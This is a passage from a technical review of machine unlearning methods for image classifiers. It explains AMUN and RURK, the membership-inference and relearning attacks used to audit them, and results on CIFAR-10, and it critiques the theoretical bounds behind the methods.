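An attacker testing a single record can't fine-tune on a group of records that share the same status, so they instead fine-tune the model on retained data with a low learning rate. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on forgotten records then rises more than accuracy on test records, and LiRA can detect the difference. An attacker who doesn't know the retained records can fine-tune on the records that LiRA most confidently classifies as members.

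The attack identified removed classes with up to 90% accuracy and was up to 1.90 times as accurate as earlier attacks. For single records, it was at most 1.12 times as accurate. The attack needs the model's parameters. Without them, the attacker can try the class version on an extracted copy of the model, but the single-record version reduces to LiRA.

Hsu and colleagues found a similar problem. One method, which lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, misclassified 14.0% of the CIFAR-10 forget images, fairly close to the retrained model's 9.5%. But one pass of fine-tuning brought its loss on those images back to within 5% of the original model's, while the retrained model needed about 17 passes. Even a model that passed the distance test could therefore fail this fine-tuning test, so an auditor who has the parameters should run both.

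## Unlearning methods that reshape the model near forgotten data

An unlearned model can match a retrained one on the forgotten records but differ from it on nearby inputs. Two methods from 2025 change the model's behaviour on those inputs. AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning) moves the decision boundary using adversarial examples of the forgotten records. RURK (robust unlearning against residual knowledge) penalises the model for recognising noisy copies of them.

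### How AMUN works

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained a ResNet without a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. It was about as confident on the removed images as on test images, and much more confident on the images it had trained on. Unlearning should therefore lower a model's confidence on the forget set to the level it has on new images, without forcing it to be wrong. Methods that raise the loss on forget records, or fine-tune on them with wrong labels, contradict what the model has learned from similar retained images and can easily ruin the model.

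AMUN takes four steps.

1. For a forget record x with label y, the owner runs 50 steps of PGD within a small ℓ2 distance ε of x.
2. If the model still predicts y, the owner doubles ε and searches again, until the model predicts another class y′. This gives a nearby adversarial example x′.
3. The owner adds x′ to the training data with the wrong label y′.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model for ten passes on the retain set, the forget set and the adversarial examples. An owner who no longer has the retain set uses only the other two.

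The forget records stay in the fine-tuning data with their correct labels, so the model has to fit two almost identical images with different labels. This usually makes it less confident in its predictions on both.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a two-class model's logit is 6 at x and falls by 12 per unit of distance towards x′, which is 0.55 away. The logit at x′ is −0.6, so the model is 65% confident in the wrong class there. Fine-tuning then lowers that logit to −3.

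| Model | Logit at x | Logit at x′ | Slope | Confidence at x | Distance from x to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.0 | −0.6 | 12 | 99.8% | 0.50 |
| After, same slope | 3.6 | −3.0 | 12 | 97.3% | 0.30 |
| After, steeper slope | 6.0 | −3.0 | 16.4 | 99.8% | 0.37 |

The boundary moves closer to x whether or not the surface becomes steeper, but confidence at x falls only if the surface can't become steep enough. The closer the adversarial example x′ is to x, the steeper the surface would have to be to keep that confidence high, so AMUN needs close adversarial examples. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues switched to a faster search that computes far fewer gradients, it found more distant examples for over 96% of the images. In the setting without the retain set, this switch raised RMIA's AUC for telling forget images from test images from 0.522 to 0.566. Their explanation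 is that the network could fit both x and the more distant x′ without changing much.

### Replacing the images or the labels

Fine-tuning on wrong labels does little harm here because the model already gives x′ the label y′. To test this explanation, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced each adversarial example and its label with one of four alternatives:

- the original image with the label y′
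- the original image with some other wrong label
- the adversarial image with some other wrong label
- a random image at the same distance from x, with the label y′

All four reduced test accuracy much more than the real adversarial examples did, especially without the retain set. The network kept most of its accuracy even after 20 passes of fine-tuning on only the real adversarial examples, all of which had wrong labels. Preserving accuracy thus depends on pairing each adversarial image with the wrong label the network predicts for it.

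The ablation reports only test accuracy, so it does not show how well each alternative makes the model forget. Boundary unlearning, an earlier method, gives some indication because it closely resembles the first alternative. It assigns each original forget image the label that a one-step adversarial search produces. When the model had to forget 10% of the data, RMIA still distinguished the forget images from test images with an AUC of 0.579. When it had to forget half, its test accuracy fell to 50.2%, compared with 92.4% for AMUN.

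### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table shows the results of forgetting a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, averaged over 27 runs. The AUC measures how well RMIA distinguishes forget images from test images, so the target is 0.5. SalUn, the strongest competing method, fine-tunes on wrong labels but changes only the parameters that matter most for the forget set.

| Method | AUC, with retain set | Test accuracy, with retain set | AUC, without retain set | Test accuracy, without retain set |
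|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.500 | 94.3% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.610 | 93.4% | 0.498 | 5.1% |
| SalUn | 0.509 | 93.1% | 0.611 | 94.5% |
| AMUN | 0.502 | 93.5% | 0.522 | 91.7% |

AMUN's lead over SalUn is small when the methods can use the retain set and much larger when they can't. Without the retain set, gradient ascent has an almost perfect AUC only because it destroyed the network, which classifies 5% of test images correctly when guessing would get 10%. After SalUn, the network still classifies every forget image correctly, and the AUC is near the 0.642 that RMIA reaches on images the network trained on. Tuning probably settled on a learning rate so low that the network barely changed.

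AMUN's advantage shrinks when deletion requests arrive one after another. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made five requests of 1,000 images each, and every method forgot less effectively as the requests went on. When the methods had access to the retain set, they fine-tuned on images that later requests would ask them to forget, which raised the network's confidence in those images. Without that access, each round weakened the whole network. The researchers suggest letting requests accumulate and handling them together.

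An average over 5,000 random images can also hide a few badly exposed ones. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that testing on random forget records underestimates the privacy risk, and that a model can match a retrained model's accuracy while treating individual records differently. The AMUN results do not include true positive rates at low false positive rates, so an AUC of 0.502 does not rule out a few badly exposed images.

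### The bound on the distance to the retrained model

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also prove a bound on how far AMUN's parameters are from the retrained model's. Let o, u and r be the parameters of the original, unlearned and retrained models, and let ℓ(u; x, y) be the loss of the unlearned model on x with label y. Then

‖u − r‖² ≤ ‖o − r‖² + (2/β)(Lδ − C),

C = ℓ(o; x′, y) + ℓ(u; x′, y′) − ℓ(r; x, y) − ℓ(r; x′, y′).

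Here δ is the distance between x and x′, L limits how fast the loss changes with the input, and β limits how fast the loss gradient changes with the parameters. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, that the original and retrained models have almost zero loss on their training data, and that the owner takes a single gradient step of size 1/β. Deep networks do not meet the convexity assumption, and AMUN fine-tunes for ten passes instead of taking a single step.

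The proof uses the standard fact that, for a smooth convex function, a gradient step of this size moves closer to any point where the function is lower than it is after the step. AMUN therefore provably approaches the retrained model if that model fits both x and x′ (with its wrong label) better than the unlearned model does. This generally requires the adversarial example to fool the retrained model too. Fitting x′ too closely weakens the guarantee, so the theorem supports stopping early.

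Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also conclude that a smaller L and a smaller δ help, but their theorem doesn't support this. One step of the proof replaces −ℓ(u; x, y), which can't be positive, with Lδ − ℓ(o; x′, y), which can't be negative under the theorem's assumptions. Replacing −ℓ(u; x, y) with zero instead gives a bound that is at least as tight and contains neither L nor δ. The experiment with the faster search is better evidence that distance matters.

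Closeness in parameters is also a doubtful goal for deep networks, because two networks retrained with different random seeds can have very different parameters even though both meet the standard exactly.

### RURK's objective

Hsu and colleagues designed RURK to reduce residual knowledge. The owner has no retrained model to measure it against, so RURK simply makes the unlearned model worse at recognising perturbed forget records. It minimises

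(average loss on the retain set) − λ × (average loss on perturbed forget records).

In the full version, the owner searches near each forget record for copies that the model still classifies correctly. The main experiments use a version that needs less computation. It makes one copy of each record by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, and keeps that copy whether or not the model classifies it correctly.

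The published algorithm has a third term that also raises the loss on the unperturbed forget records. On CIFAR-10, this term has a weight of 0.03 and the noisy copies have a weight of 0.00045, about 67 times smaller. With these weights, RURK is close to an older method, NegGrad+, which uses no noisy copies and gives the unperturbed forget records a weight of 0.001. RURK also fine-tunes for two passes instead of one. Comparing RURK with NegGrad+ therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

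Hsu and colleagues compared the methods after removing half of CIFAR-10's aeroplanes. The average gap is the mean difference, in percentage points, between the unlearned model and the retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the share of forget images that a simple membership attack classifies as non-members. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on the retain set and to diverge from it on the forget set.

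| Method | Forget images misclassified | Forget images the attack calls non-members | Average gap | Passes to relearn the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 9.5% | 22.5% | 0 | 17 |
| RURK | 14.6% | 18.2% | 2.65 | over 30 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 18.2% | 2.71 | 1 |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | 7.1% | 4.84 | over 30 |

The difference of 0.06 between RURK and NegGrad+ means little, since the share of forget images that RURK misclassified had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over three trials. The methods differ more clearly in relearning, since a model unlearned with NegGrad+ relearns the forget images in only one pass. But a model unlearned with RURK takes longer to relearn them than a model that never saw them, so it also departs from the standard.

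The evidence for the noise is better on the smaller set of 1,000 images, where the noisy copies and the originals had equal weight. RURK misclassified none of the forget images without noise, 5.7% with noise of 0.03 and 29.7% with noise of 0.10, while the retrained model misclassified 8.3%. The average gap was smallest at 0.03, the value Hsu and colleagues use elsewhere. An owner without a retrained model could not choose the noise this way.

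### The trade-off with certified unlearning

Hsu and colleagues describe a trade-off between removing residual knowledge and being provably indistinguishable from a retrained model. Without perturbations, RURK's objective reduces to one from earlier work on certified unlearning. If the owner minimises that objective with noisy gradient steps, the resulting model is provably close to a retrained one, within a parameter ε. The guarantee weakens (ε increases) as the loss becomes less smooth, and Hsu and colleagues argue that larger perturbations make it less smooth.

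The argument is informal and is based on the claim that the loss on the perturbed copies grows with the size of the region searched. But RURK's full version looks for the copies with the lowest loss, and a larger region cannot raise that minimum. With random noise the loss does tend to grow, although a higher loss need not be less smooth. A larger ε also means a weaker guarantee, which is not evidence that the models actually differ more.

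The RURK models in the experiments have no such guarantee, because Hsu and colleagues added no noise to the gradient steps. Their measurements show a practical drawback to larger perturbations, since increasing the perturbation from 0.03 to 0.10 on the smaller set raised the average gap from 2.60 to 14.60.

### Does passing one test mean passing the others?

In class unlearning, a network retrained without automobiles tends to classify them as trucks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's attack for detecting removed classes trains a small classifier to recognise trucks from the network's truck logit, then counts how many automobiles the classifier accepts. Unlearning methods that did well on standard tests failed against this attack. Fine-tuning towards an estimate of the retrained model's probabilities reduced the remaining difference from it on this attack by 46% compared with the best earlier method.

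RURK shows a similar difference between the forget records and the points around them. The table gives the share of noisy copies of the CIFAR-10 forget images that each model misclassified, and how often each model's prediction differed from the retrained model's.

| Noise | Retrained: wrong | RURK: wrong | Original: differs from retrained | RURK: differs from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 15.2% |
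| 0.013 | 14.8% | 23.3% | 14.6% | 24.0% |
| 0.031 | 26.7% | 61.9% | 25.9% | 53.1% |

On the images without added noise, RURK's error rate is within one percentage point of the retrained model's. At about the noise level used in its training, RURK makes more than twice as many errors as the retrained model. The original model from before unlearning agrees with the retrained model more often than RURK does at every noise level. On the smaller set, RURK agrees with the retrained model more often than the other methods do at low noise, so the problem may depend on the settings.

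This is not a failure under the residual knowledge measure. The model would probably fail a distance test, though, because a model that misclassifies 62% of noisy copies is likely to have its boundary too close to many of the forget images. Nobody has published the distances needed to check this.

There is less evidence for AMUN. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured adversarial distances in ordinary networks and in networks with a limited slope, but not after unlearning, and the thesis doesn't test this either. The discussion below is therefore inference from how the method works.

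AMUN moves the boundary towards each forget record in the direction that an adversarial search would take. A retrained model's boundary should also be closer to the record than the original's, but the owner tunes AMUN to match accuracy and confidence, not distance. In the invented example, suppose the retrained model has a logit of 3.6 at x and a slope of 12, which puts its boundary 0.30 away. AMUN could reach the same logit at x while pushing the logit at x′ down to −8, which would make the slope 21 and put the boundary only 0.17 away. Tests of confidence at x would show no difference between the two models, but a distance test would show that AMUN had moved the boundary too close.

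If the boundary has moved mainly in the direction of x′, random noise would probably not reveal the change. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 moves an image by only about 0.03 in any one direction, so few noisy copies would cross the boundary whether it is 0.17 or 0.30 away. AMUN could therefore pass a test of residual knowledge but fail a distance test.

Some published AUCs suggest that AMUN over-corrects when conditions change. An AUC below 0.5 means that forget images look less like members than new images do. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used adversarial examples computed on a different network, the AUC was 0.487 with the retain set and 0.483 without it. On an adversarially trained network, it was 0.472 with the retain set and 0.546 without it. Hsu and colleagues ask whether adversarial training makes unlearning harder, and the last two AUCs suggest that it can.

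AMUN may also leave a trace because it trains the unlearned model on x′. *WARP* (2025) tests unlearning against an attacker who has the parameters of both the original and unlearned models and knows the unlearning algorithm and its settings. This attacker could run AMUN's search for a candidate record on the original model and query both models with the resulting x′. If the record was forgotten, the unlearned model should be much more confident than the original in the wrong label at x′. For example, the logit might fall from −0.6 to −3, raising confidence in that label from 65% to 95%. A retrained model never trained on x′, so it should not show such a rise.

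The attacker in Fu, Naderloui and colleagues' experiments would find this harder, having neither the parameters nor any knowledge of the unlearning method.
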